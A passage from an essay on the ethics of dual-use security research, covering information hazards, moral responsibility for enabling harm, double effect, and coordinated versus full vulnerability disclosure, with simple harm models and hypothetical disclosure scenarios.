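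Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The clinic script would be a *data hazard*, because the danger lies in the details. With an *idea hazard*, learning that an attack is possible can be enough for a capable adversary, even without the details. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points out a dangerous fact that is already public, which saves adversaries the trouble of searching for it. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, criminals would learn from a lawsuit against the clinic team that the software is worth examining.

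### Is only the attacker to blame?

The usual defence of publishing runs roughly as follows:

1. A published exploit harms nobody until somebody uses it.
2. The attacker chooses freely to use it.
3. When another person's free choice comes between an act and a harm, only that person is responsible for the harm.
4. So the researchers are not responsible for the attack.
5. Researchers may ignore harms for which they are not responsible.
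6. So they may publish.

One person's free choice doesn't clear everyone who acted earlier. If a guard sells a burglar the keys to a bank, the burglar is fully to blame for the theft, but the guard deserves plenty of blame as well. Douglas similarly points out that most people think arms manufacturers should consider how customers will use their weapons, even though the manufacturers don't fire them or intend the misuse.

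Still, if people were responsible for everything others did with their work, nobody could teach chemistry or sell ladders. The defence needs a narrower claim about which contributions make a person responsible for what others do.

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing, enabling and allowing harm. Researchers who run an attack script against a clinic *do* harm. If they give the script to other people, they *enable* harm by supplying the means. If they tell nobody about the flaw the script exploits, they *allow* whatever harm criminals do after finding it on their own.

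Suzanne Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (2013), uses two examples to distinguish enabling harm from allowing it. In one, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless you reveal where a Jewish family is hiding. If you refuse, you foresee the torture, but you don't give the torturers the means to carry it out. In the other, you take a job as a bartender, knowing that you will almost certainly serve somebody who then drives drunk. Publishing an exploit is more like serving the drink, because it gives attackers a means of doing harm.

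Uniacke suggests that people are responsible for harm somebody else does if they could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or opportunity. By "responsible" she means they must take the harm into account beforehand and answer for it afterwards. A good enough justification can still clear them of blame. They also have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm. The clinic team might therefore owe the clinics instructions for detecting the attack, and some help for those that can't install the patch.

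Researchers may object that they intended only to help defenders. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that people are responsible only for what they intend. John Forge, in *Responsible Dual Use*, replies that we ordinarily hold people responsible for what they foresee as well, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. If a carriage door is open when a train leaves, he argues, the guard is to blame for not noticing but a passenger is not, because checking the doors is the guard's job. By the same reasoning, security researchers have less excuse than most people for failing to foresee an attack, because imagining attacks is their job.

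*Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require knowing of any particular attacker. *Complicity* means knowingly contributing to somebody else's wrong. Researchers who sell the clinic script to a known blackmailer are complicit in the blackmail. If they post it online without asking who might run it, they are negligent at most, although the patients may suffer just as much. The free-choice defence doesn't answer a charge of negligence, but it is plausible against a charge of complicity, because the researchers who posted the script didn't join anyone's plan.

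Researchers also say that someone else would soon have published the attack anyway. Douglas doubts that holding back makes so little difference. In January 2012, scientists working on bird flu voluntarily paused research that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. Douglas adds that a person may have a reason not to join a group that together does wrong, even if their own contribution makes no difference, as many people believe about carbon emissions.

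Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore what others are likely to publish and ask what policy the whole field should follow. That is a good question for a field small enough to coordinate, as the bird flu researchers were. It is less useful if hundreds of criminals are already looking for the flaw, because they won't follow the policy. In that case the researchers can fairly say that their paper adds little, because attackers would find the flaw themselves, not because other researchers would publish it.

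### Double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* gives intention a more precise role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good that they could not permissibly cause as a means to the same good. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas used this idea to explain how killing in self-defence could be permissible although private persons must never intend to kill. The defender intends to save their own life and only foresees the attacker's death.

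Uniacke gives the four traditional conditions:

1. The act itself must be good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person must not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect must come from the act and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect must be important enough to compensate for the bad one.

The table applies them to researchers who release an exploit with their paper.

| Why or how they release it | Verdict |
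|---|---|
| They use a confidential document that they promised not to reveal | Probably forbidden, because the act itself breaks a promise |
| They are angry with the maker and want its customers robbed | Forbidden, because they intend the harm |
| They think the maker will improve its software only after some robberies, and want these to happen | Forbidden, because the good comes from the harm |
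| They want other scientists to check the result | Permissible if the benefit is large enough |

A harder case involves a maker that has ignored the researchers' warnings for a year, so they release the exploit to frighten it into writing a patch. Uniacke suggests asking whether a plan would still succeed if the expected harm did not occur. This plan would, because the maker might act out of fear before anybody attacked, so the attacks look like a side effect. But the maker is afraid only because the release has put the patients who use its product in more danger, and the researchers are using that danger to pressure it. If exposing people to a serious risk is itself a bad effect, the release achieves its good effect by means of a bad one, which the doctrine of double effect forbids. I find this reading more convincing, since the patients never agreed to be used this way.

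Most researchers don't want anyone robbed, and they publish code so that others can check their results or test their own systems. They easily meet every condition except the one about proportion, so whether they may publish depends on that one. Suppose the full clinic script would help clinics test themselves and so prevent 60 break-ins, but would let amateurs carry out 40 others. The benefit is larger than the harm, though people who think that enabling a break-in is worse than failing to prevent one might want a wider margin.

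Suppose the team could release a script that only reports whether the check is missing. It might prevent 55 break-ins and lead to five others, because a few people would work out how to add the rest of the attack. Fuller statements of the doctrine require people to achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can, so the team should release the weaker script. A utilitarian would agree without needing to consider anyone's intentions.

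The encyclopedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use* presents the two ideas as parallel, but Uniacke points out that they differ in how well people can predict the harm. In a typical case of double effect, people know that the harm is certain or very likely, whereas in dual-use research they often can't estimate its probability because it depends on what strangers decide. This makes it hardest to judge whether the benefits are proportionate to the harm in dual-use research, where that judgment matters most.

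Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, gives an invented example that shows how much such an estimate can matter. A flu study has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected result is a net loss of 2,500 lives. The study would break even if the chance of an attack were 2.5%, but nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of such an attack from a 5% chance. Security researchers can estimate their risks somewhat better, because break-ins are common enough to count.

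### What biology can teach, and what it can't

Much of the writing on dual use is about the life sciences. According to *Dual-use decision making*, policymakers took notice of the subject in 2001, when Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed all the vaccinated mice and 60% of those with genetic resistance. The work might have helped control plagues of rodents, but somebody might also have used it to make a human poxvirus deadlier.

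In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, stated that a scientist's good conscience "does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of their work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement.

Frida Kuhlau and colleagues have tried to work out what due care requires of life scientists. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* summarises the duties they discuss, which include not publishing sensitive information, limiting access to dangerous materials, and reporting activities of concern. Security researchers could adopt all of these with small changes. They could leave a working exploit out of a paper, restrict access to their collection of live malware, and report a customer who seems to be planning an attack.

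Kuhlau and colleagues also propose a *precautionary principle*, which requires the scientific community to take precautions when there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate research threatens health or security. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports an objection by Steve Clarke, who asks why ordinary cost-benefit analysis would need this supplement when it already counts serious risks. In computer security, nearly every paper about a serious vulnerability raises a credible concern, so the principle doesn't help researchers tell which papers need unusual precautions. Its most useful feature may be that it gives the duty to the whole community, because a single team can't set up a safe way of sharing exploits.

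Miller and Selgelid (2008) conclude in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harmful misuse is great. This advice fits biology better than most security research. The Australian team made a new virus, whereas the clinics' flaw existed before anyone studied it. The advice does fit researchers who want to invent a new kind of malware.

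Knowledge also spreads differently in security and biology. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* criticises ethical discussions that treat data as packets moving from one user to the next, and *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* similarly questions whether dual use is a property of a "piece" of research. But a working exploit does move like a packet, because anyone can copy the file and run it, while somebody with a paper about a virus still needs materials and laboratory skill. In this respect publishing is riskier in security, although a patch is also as easy to copy as an exploit, whereas a vaccine is harder to reproduce.

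Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) note in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that biological weapons may replicate themselves. Computer worms do too, sometimes faster than their creators expect. But an infected computer, unlike a patient, can be disconnected and have its software reinstalled.

### When publication helps the defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields by their *offence-defence balance*, or how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders. In their account, this balance depends mostly on whether a good defence exists and how easily it reaches the people who need it.

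| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | Can it reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| A software vulnerability | Often a complete patch within weeks | Often, through automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up the master-key system | Slowly, since people must replace locks by hand |
| How to make a new virus | Perhaps none; there is no vaccine for HIV | Not if there is none |
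| How to enrich uranium for bombs | None that is adequate | No |
| How to fake a person's voice | People could stop trusting voices on the telephone | With difficulty, because the habit is useful |

Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published the master-key method in 2003, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this as a clash between two cultures of disclosure. Each culture made some sense in its own field, because programmers were used to flaws that someone could fix in a month, while locksmiths dealt with flawed locks that remained in use for decades.

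Publishing an attack can reduce break-ins if it leads people to repair the flaw faster. Suppose 1,000 clinics are unpatched, and attackers break into one exposed clinic in a thousand each week. Without a paper, the clinics install the patch at a steady rate over a year, so each is exposed for 26 weeks on average and there are about 26 break-ins. With the paper, attacks are five times as frequent, but the alarmed clinics all install the patch within eight weeks. Each is then exposed for only four weeks on average, and there are about 20 break-ins. Average exposure has fallen by a factor of 6.5, so publication helps as long as attacks increase by a smaller factor than that. If nobody can repair the flaw, as with the bankrupt company's implant, the time of exposure hardly changes and almost any increase in attacks leads to more break-ins.

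Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. They think this is less often true of AI research, because people can't patch their social habits. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't compare the number of attacks before and after publication. Software also varies too much for a single verdict. A company may fix a flaw in its website in an afternoon, but a flaw in a cheap internet camera may last as long as the camera. Researchers should therefore find out how owners will get the repair before relying on the field's usual publication practices.

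### Who gains power

Comparing attackers and defenders is useful only if we know which side to support. Police who break into a kidnapper's phone are attackers, and a government that patches its censorship system is a defender.

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) argues that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what with information. Cryptographers therefore do political work, even if they aren't activists. Ordinary encryption tends to favour the weak, since a person with a cheap computer can keep a secret from a state. *Identity-based encryption*, which lets you encrypt a message using only the recipient's e-mail address, tends to favour the powerful. A central authority issues everyone's secret keys and can normally read everything, so a government that wants the messages can get them through that authority.

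Rogaway argues that technologies have built-in tendencies which are hard to reverse. For example, the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip designed to give the government access to the keys, failed completely. Rogaway is answering the objection that mathematics is neutral, because a theorem is true whoever uses it and the same encryption can protect a dissident's letters or stop a customer from copying a film. Rogaway quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier's remark that "math has no agency", and accepts that the system around the mathematics can change who benefits.

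The objection is right about theorems but doesn't show that researchers' choices are neutral. Researchers choose which theorems to look for, often with public money. Rogaway offers some evidence that cryptographers avoid political subjects. He compares two influential papers from the early 1980s, one that showed how to hide who is writing to whom and one that put encryption on a rigorous mathematical footing. The ten most-cited papers that built on the first appeared in entirely different journals and conferences from the ten that built on the second, and mostly outside cryptography's main ones. This is weak evidence of avoidance, because the sample is only twenty papers and work on two topics can end up in different places for many reasons.

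It can also be hard to predict who will benefit. Rosenbloom's *Cryptography and Collective Power* extends Rogaway's argument to grassroots political groups and finds that cryptography has both helped and hindered them. An exploit for a messaging app could likewise help the police catch a murderer and help another country's police find a journalist. Before releasing it, researchers should consider who is most likely to use it first and whether its targets could protect themselves.

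Forge and Rogaway disagree about whether researchers must do more than avoid harm. Forge thinks avoiding harm is a duty, while preventing harm is an ideal that people should be encouraged to pursue. Rogaway thinks researchers must also try to promote the social good. Forge's view permits a cryptographer to spend a career on harmless puzzles, but Rogaway would expect the cryptographer to justify that choice if they could have helped protect people from mass surveillance. Rogaway's standard is hard to apply because researchers disagree about what the social good is, but it is a useful reminder that a harmless paper can still be a poor use of scarce talent.

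Some scientists think they may choose their work without considering its uses, a view Douglas calls *scientific isolationism*. The best argument for it is a *division of moral labour*. A defence lawyer can argue for one side because a court looks after justice, and perhaps researchers can pursue the truth because somebody else guards against misuse. Douglas accepts that this could be efficient, but it works only if somebody else is actually guarding against misuse. University ethics boards mostly examine how researchers carry out a study, and many security papers never reach a board. The clinic team would therefore have to estimate the risk of misuse itself, or find someone who will.

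## Whom to tell about a vulnerability, and when

The team that found the flaw in the clinics' appointment software also has to decide who hears about it first. It can follow one of three policies:

- *Non-disclosure*: tell neither the maker nor the public.
- *Full disclosure*: publish everything at once, so that the maker finds out when everybody else does.
- *Coordinated disclosure*: tell those who can repair the flaw first, and the public later, by an agreed or announced date.

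The moral case for non-disclosure is that a flaw hurts nobody if no one else finds it, and a researcher who keeps quiet doesn't help attackers. Spy agencies also want to keep flaws secret so that they can use them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes how US agencies decide together whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the maker, based partly on how likely somebody else is to find it.

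Supporters of full disclosure argue that people have a right to know about a danger in their own computers, and that some can protect themselves by switching off a feature or a machine. They also want to pressure makers. Companies once threatened well-meaning researchers with legal action, and Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, credits the full disclosure movement with teaching them that this was counterproductive.

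In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the maker about a vulnerability first and the users later, which gives the maker a head start on attackers. A utilitarian can support this because it usually prevents break-ins. A Kantian can support it if the delay is short and most users would agree to the delay, though someone else is still deciding what users may know.

Many people call this "responsible disclosure". Valsorda dislikes the name as "a morally loaded term", and Kohno and colleagues note that it favours one view of what responsible behaviour is. They are right, because under that name a researcher who publishes after a maker has ignored a year of warnings would be irresponsible by definition, when people need to argue about whether she is.

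### What if nobody else would have found it?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that even coordinated disclosure may do more harm than good. When a maker releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw, and many owners take months to install the fix. So warning the maker leads to some break-ins that silence might have prevented.

Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If criminals find the flaw first, they exploit it privately for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before somebody notices and the maker releases a patch. The total is then C_priv + C_pub. If p is the chance that criminals would find the flaw on their own, telling the maker reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

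p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose C_pub is 200 and C_priv is 100. Researchers should then tell the maker only if criminals have more than a two-in-three chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Rescorla tried to estimate p, the chance that two people find the same flaw, from public records of 1,391 vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer in a given program as it ages. The records showed little sign of this. If the supply is practically endless, p is close to zero.

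Rescorla argued that even if criminals would eventually find every flaw, a later break-in is better than an earlier one. Discounting future harm by 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that disclosure is worthwhile only if a flaw that criminals find first does about 12% more harm than one that researchers find first. Economists discount money because people can invest it, but many philosophers deny that a theft matters less just because it happens next year. Without the discount, any private exploitation would justify telling the maker. Rescorla's better reason for preferring a later break-in is that people may have stopped using the program by then.

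Rescorla limited the argument to routine flaws of known kinds. It doesn't apply if criminals are already using the flaw, or if the research reveals a new class of flaws. It is also weaker if owners install patches automatically, because C_pub is then small.

Cramer (2004), in *Paper announcement*, objected to inferring a low p from the large number of flaws in software and the small number that people had found. Another critic, Thor Lancelot Simon, said that in his experience people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla (2004), in a discussion also called *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, conceded that the question was open and needed more study.

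### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment and Schechter replied to Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with more careful records of a single system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They used its archive of every code change to work out when each flaw had entered the code. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

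So the supply of flaws seems to shrink, though slowly. The old flaws discovered had survived for a median of at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so part of the fall in discoveries may reflect fading interest. But Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become more secure (*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*).

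Rediscovery becomes more likely as the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks. Herr and colleagues measured how often it happens by counting flaws that two different parties had reported before the maker announced a patch. Among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them serious, 12.7% had a second discoverer. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones, but only 2 of 57 for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

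In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied data that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had obtained on a secret stockpile of more than 200 exploits. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and targeted flaws that had no public patch when the exploits' owners found them. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. In 2017, CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the study's rediscovery rate was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

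The two rates differ so much partly because they describe different kinds of flaws. Thousands of people hunt for flaws in Chrome, many of them with similar tools, whereas the owners of a stockpile have reason to keep the flaws that others are unlikely to find. Researchers should therefore consider which kind they have. If a student found the flaw in an afternoon with a free tool, the higher rate is the better guide.

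Herr and colleagues counted people who reported what they found, and Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public. Neither study therefore measured how often criminals rediscover a flaw, and neither would include a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

### What waiting is worth

An invented model shows how much depends on the rate. It makes these assumptions:

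- While attackers know about an unpatched flaw, they do 100 units of harm a month.
- The maker needs three months to write a patch, and starts as soon as it hears of the flaw.
- Once the patch is out, attackers do another 200 units of harm to people who install it late.
- Attackers who don't yet know about the flaw have the same chance of finding it at the start of each month.
- Only harm in the first 36 months counts. If the researchers say nothing, nobody repairs the flaw in that time.

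| Chance that attackers find the flaw | Coordinated disclosure | Immediate publication | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 201 | 500 | 55 |
| 1% a month | 206 | 500 | 594 |
| 50% a month | 412 | 500 | 3,500 |

Immediate publication causes 500 units of harm, however likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own, because they have three months to exploit it before the patch and can then attack people who install the patch late. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each month, coordinated disclosure adds only 6 units to the unavoidable 200 from late installation. Silence does more harm at that rate. Attackers have only a 30% chance of finding the flaw within 36 months, but those who do can use it for about 20 months on average. If the chance is 1% a year, silence does the least harm, as Rescorla argued.

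Silence and coordinated disclosure would do equal harm if other people independently found about 3.7% of undisclosed vulnerabilities each year. RAND's estimate is 5.7%, and at that rate coordinated disclosure would do less harm, about 203 compared with 307 for silence.

But the result depends heavily on the last assumption. Rescorla cites an estimate that vulnerabilities known only to criminals leak after about a month. Suppose somebody notices the attacks after a month and the maker then takes its usual three months to fix the flaw. Each rediscovery then causes a loss of 4 × 100 + 200, or 600. At a rediscovery rate of 1% a month, the loss from silence is about 182. At RAND's rate it is about 97, less than half the loss from coordinated disclosure.

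Rescorla's argument is therefore stronger than its critics allowed, at least for flaws that criminals would reveal by exploiting them on a large scale. It is weaker for flaws that spies would use against a few people. The long lives of the exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied suggest that a skilled group can keep such flaws secret for years.

The model also gives all harm the same weight. When researchers tell the maker, they help to bring about the 200 units of harm that follow the patch, whereas if they stay silent they only allow harm. Someone who thinks enabling harm is worse than allowing it could give those 200 units extra weight. At 1% a month, they would have to count them about three times over before silence became the better choice. That seems too much to me, because the people harmed after a patch have at least had a chance to install it.

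### Why set a deadline?

A maker that can keep researchers quiet indefinitely has less reason to fix a flaw quickly. Many researchers therefore announce a date on which they will publish, whether or not a patch is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days under the policy it announced in 2021. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that people can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports from researchers to makers, has long used 45 days.

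Disclosure deadlines of 45 or 90 days are somewhat arbitrary, and a flaw in a cloud service takes less time to fix than one in a pacemaker. The harder moral question is what to do when the deadline passes without a patch. Publishing then exposes users who did nothing wrong to attack because of the maker's delay.

For a single flaw, the case for keeping to the deadline can be weak. In the model, if a maker will act only under public pressure, its users suffer 594 units of harm if the researchers never publish and about 506 if they publish after three months. If the rate of rediscovery were slightly lower, never publishing would do less harm.

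Deadlines are much easier to justify as a general practice. Suppose 60% of makers would patch promptly without a deadline, and 95% would if they knew that researchers always kept to one. At 1% a month, the average harm per flaw falls from about 361 to 221, even though researchers sometimes publish flaws that have no patch. Rule consequentialism is most convincing here, because the rule works by changing what makers expect, and each exception weakens it. An exception is still reasonable if the maker has nearly finished, or if even an honest maker would need more time to produce a patch.

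### When an AI system finds the flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on an *embargo*, a period when everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote on a mailing list for open-source security that he was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found with a large language model (LLM), since other people could easily find them too. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) defends this position. Bachmeyer had written earlier that such flaws "should be considered already publicly known". Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, supplied some evidence by noting that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws to the company during the embargo.

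Valsorda argues more broadly that maintainers now owe less to the people who send reports, but owe their users as much as ever. Maintainers used to owe researchers a quick reply and public credit because researchers gave them an insight and time to use it before attackers had it, both of which were scarce. In Valsorda's view, neither is scarce now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. Maintainers have more trouble working out which of the many possible flaws are real.

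According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that flaws now stay secret for less time because AI agents can turn public clues about them into working exploits, so projects need to release patches faster. Open-source projects often reveal such clues during development, because anyone can read the changes to their code.

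Others doubt that embargoes have lost their value. ROI AI (2026), also in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without hearing that any was a duplicate, and called it careless to make vulnerability reports public. A dozen reports are weak evidence, because even if none was a duplicate, the true rate of duplicates could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. But Lang gave no rate, and people are more likely to mention a duplicate than the absence of one.

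In the model, waiting for the patch still saves 88 units out of 500 at a 50% monthly chance of rediscovery. Cutting the time for the patch from three months to one would save about 162 more. This suggests that if Lang and Valsorda are right, a project with limited staff should put speed ahead of secrecy, though it needn't give up secrecy where keeping it takes little effort.

At such a high rate, publishing at once is also better than waiting if the warning lets users avoid more than about 29% of the harm that attackers would do before the patch. At 1% a month, the warning would have to prevent more than 98% of it. Early publication is therefore a good option for a flaw in an optional feature that people can switch off, but not for a flaw in a pacemaker.

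Figures from the first half of 2026 suggest that AI has so far made less difference to attacks than to discovery. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. CyberScoop (2026) reports that this matches the rate for vulnerabilities in general. But attackers are getting faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that half of the exploited flaws had a first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier. About 23% had one on or before the day of disclosure.

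If attackers ignore nearly 99 published flaws in 100, as these figures suggest, the average harm that follows a patch is smaller than Rescorla feared, which strengthens the case for telling makers. But the figures count only confirmed attacks. They also don't show that embargoes are unnecessary, because they mostly describe what happened after disclosure, and embargoes may have helped keep the rate of attacks low.

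Reporting vulnerabilities also burdens the maintainers who must answer the reports, a problem few people considered in 2004. The project that maintains curl, a program that transfers data between computers, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after receiving many worthless ones. It then received better reports, and more of them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who expects the "avalanche" of good reports to overload maintainers further. In June the project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports for a month. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but then could not find an argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

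A researcher who can produce a hundred vulnerability reports in a night has a duty to the person who must read them. The researcher should check that each flaw is real, send the most dangerous ones first, and offer a patch where possible. Otherwise a report about a trivial flaw may delay the repair of a serious one. If the maintainers are volunteers, setting a 90-day deadline on each of a hundred reports is unfair, because they can't meet those deadlines even by working harder.

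### When the patch takes years

Researchers who break an encryption method may have no single maker to tell, and replacing the method can take years. Three disclosures in 2026 show how the right disclosure policy depends on who already uses the method.

In July Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so an embargo would have protected no users, and publication kept a weak design out of future products.

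On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is also meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, while the others support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the current US standards but expected the attack to improve. Publication was riskier here because others can build on the attack. But an attacker would also need a powerful quantum computer, and cryptographers can't judge whether the standards are safe without seeing the method. The benefits of publishing probably outweigh the risk as long as the standards hold.

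The discoveries that US agencies announced on 2 December affect encryption already in use, and a version of the model supports the companies' decision to withhold their methods. If everybody needed 36 months to replace the encryption and the other figures stayed the same, publishing the method at once would cause 3,800 units of harm. Withholding it would cause about 794 if attackers had a 1% chance of finding it each month.

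A public warning that leaves out the method still gives attackers a hint, but it may also make people replace their systems sooner. Suppose the warning raises attackers' chances to 5% a month and cuts the replacement time to 12 months. The expected harm then falls to about 527. If people still take the full 36 months, it rises to about 2,200. So the warning is justified only if it makes people replace their systems faster, and this is a reason to tell them which ones to replace first.

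The choice of whom to tell privately also matters. The NSA also breaks codes, so for some users it is an attacker. A company that tells only its own government gives that government time to read messages that others think are safe. Researchers could reduce this problem by also telling trusted cryptographers in several countries, though each additional person told makes a leak more likely. I think they should accept some of that risk, because people outside the United States rely on the same encryption.

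### Hostile makers

Kohno and colleagues wrote disclosure scenarios, D1 to D7, in which the product's maker may not deserve the researchers' trust. The product holds the retirement savings of ten million people, who cannot move their money elsewhere. As long as attackers can exploit the flaw, they reach 15% of the users each month, and each victim could lose a quarter of their savings.

The maker needs six months to write a patch. If the researchers publish first, attackers will be ready after three months, which leaves three months of attacks. Otherwise attackers will find the flaw themselves and be ready after a year. If they reach different people each month, the number of victims is as follows:

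| Scenario | How the maker reacts to a private warning | Victims if the researchers warn it first | Victims if they publish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Writes a patch and doesn't sue | None | 4.5 million |
| D2 | Sues to stop publication and does nothing until attacks begin | 9 million | 4.5 million |
| D5 | Sues, but writes a patch | None | 4.5 million |

In D1 every theory supports warning the maker. In D2 a consequentialist would publish. A deontologist may hesitate, because the researchers would be giving thieves the means to rob 4.5 million people. But thieves will attack even if the researchers don't publish, and publishing lowers each user's chance of being robbed from 90% to 45%. Since nobody knows who the victims will be, every user has reason to agree to publication. The maker has no complaint either, because the reason for warning it first was to let it protect its users.

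In D3 the researchers know only that other companies in the industry behave like the one in D2. Let q be the chance that this company does too. Warning it first leads to 9q million victims on average, so the researchers should publish first only if q is above one half. Judging a company by its industry is less objectionable than judging a person by their group, but the researchers should still look for better evidence. For example, a lawyer could ask the company, without mentioning a flaw, whether it promises not to sue researchers.

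D4 adds uncertainty about the attackers, who may never find the flaw on their own. If r is the chance that they find it before the lawsuit ends, publication reduces the expected number of victims in that period only if q × r is above one half. Researchers who are 80% sure that the company is hostile (q = 0.8) would also have to be more than 62.5% sure that attackers will find the flaw in that time. Many researchers who distrust a company probably couldn't honestly claim to be that sure of both.

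In D5 the researchers have already decided to publish, as in D2. The day before publication, they learn that the company now repairs flaws promptly, though it will still sue. The lawsuit would silence them for three years, but they are tenured professors who don't need the paper. They should warn the company. The company would wrong them by suing, but that doesn't entitle them to expose its users, who have no part in the lawsuit.

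### A student's career

D6 is the same except that the lead researcher is a doctoral student and the publication is the student's dissertation. If the company sues, the student must either give up a job offer and spend another year or two on a new project, or leave without the degree. The department has decided that the student should go ahead unless the student's advisor steps in by the end of the day.

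The advisor should warn the company, despite having special duties to the student. A utilitarian who treats the student as one person among ten million may seem to miss these duties, but they mainly require the advisor to spend time, money and influence on the student's behalf. They don't permit the advisor to protect the student by helping thieves rob 4.5 million strangers.

The student will then sacrifice a lot for other people, and the university owes something in return. It could pay for the extra time, ask the employer to wait, or let examiners read the dissertation in confidence. Kohno and colleagues mention that real researchers might also report a flaw anonymously or through a body such as CERT. If the company didn't know whom to sue, the student could make a smaller sacrifice by waiting six months for the patch and then defending the dissertation.

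The department also deserves some blame, because it chose the option that was more dangerous for the company's users and left the advisor only hours to change the decision. If a supervisor asks whether the maker is likely to sue before the project starts, they can keep such a paper from becoming the last chapter of a student's dissertation.

### Users who are doing wrong

In D7 the company doesn't sue and repairs flaws promptly, but it runs a website for sharing sexual images of people who never agreed to it. The company operates legally through a loophole, while the users who upload the images break the law. An attacker could exploit the flaw to learn each account holder's name, e-mail address and history of uploads.

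Exposing the uploaders might deter others and help victims find out who betrayed them. It might also lead to blackmail or violence, and draw more viewers to the images. Some accounts may be in an innocent person's name, because someone could have opened them with a stolen e-mail account. So a consequentialist cannot easily argue for publishing the flaw.

A deontologist can separate ordinary users' claim that researchers shouldn't help criminals attack them from their claim that researchers should help protect them. Users who uploaded the images have weakened the second claim much more than the first. They can't reasonably complain if the police identify them, but an anonymous blackmailer has no authority to punish anybody, and a mob can't be trusted to check whose name is on an account.

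I don't think researchers have a duty to warn the company, because a warning would help it keep its customers' secrets and stay in business. They may leave the flaw unpublished and take what they know to the police or to an organisation that supports the victims. They should not use the flaw to collect the names themselves.

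## The case for institutional review, and the case against

The advisor in scenario D6 has until the end of the day to choose between ten million people's savings and one student's dissertation, and nobody outside the department will check the choice. Researchers who scan the internet or release an exploit often decide in much the same way. Supporters of *institutional review* want somebody outside the team to examine such decisions, with some power to delay, change or stop a study. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

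1. Some dual-use studies put people outside the research team at serious risk.
2. Each team judges that risk alone, and gains something if it decides to go ahead.
3. Existing review boards don't cover the risk.
4. Review would prevent more harm than it would cause.
5. So institutions should review these studies.
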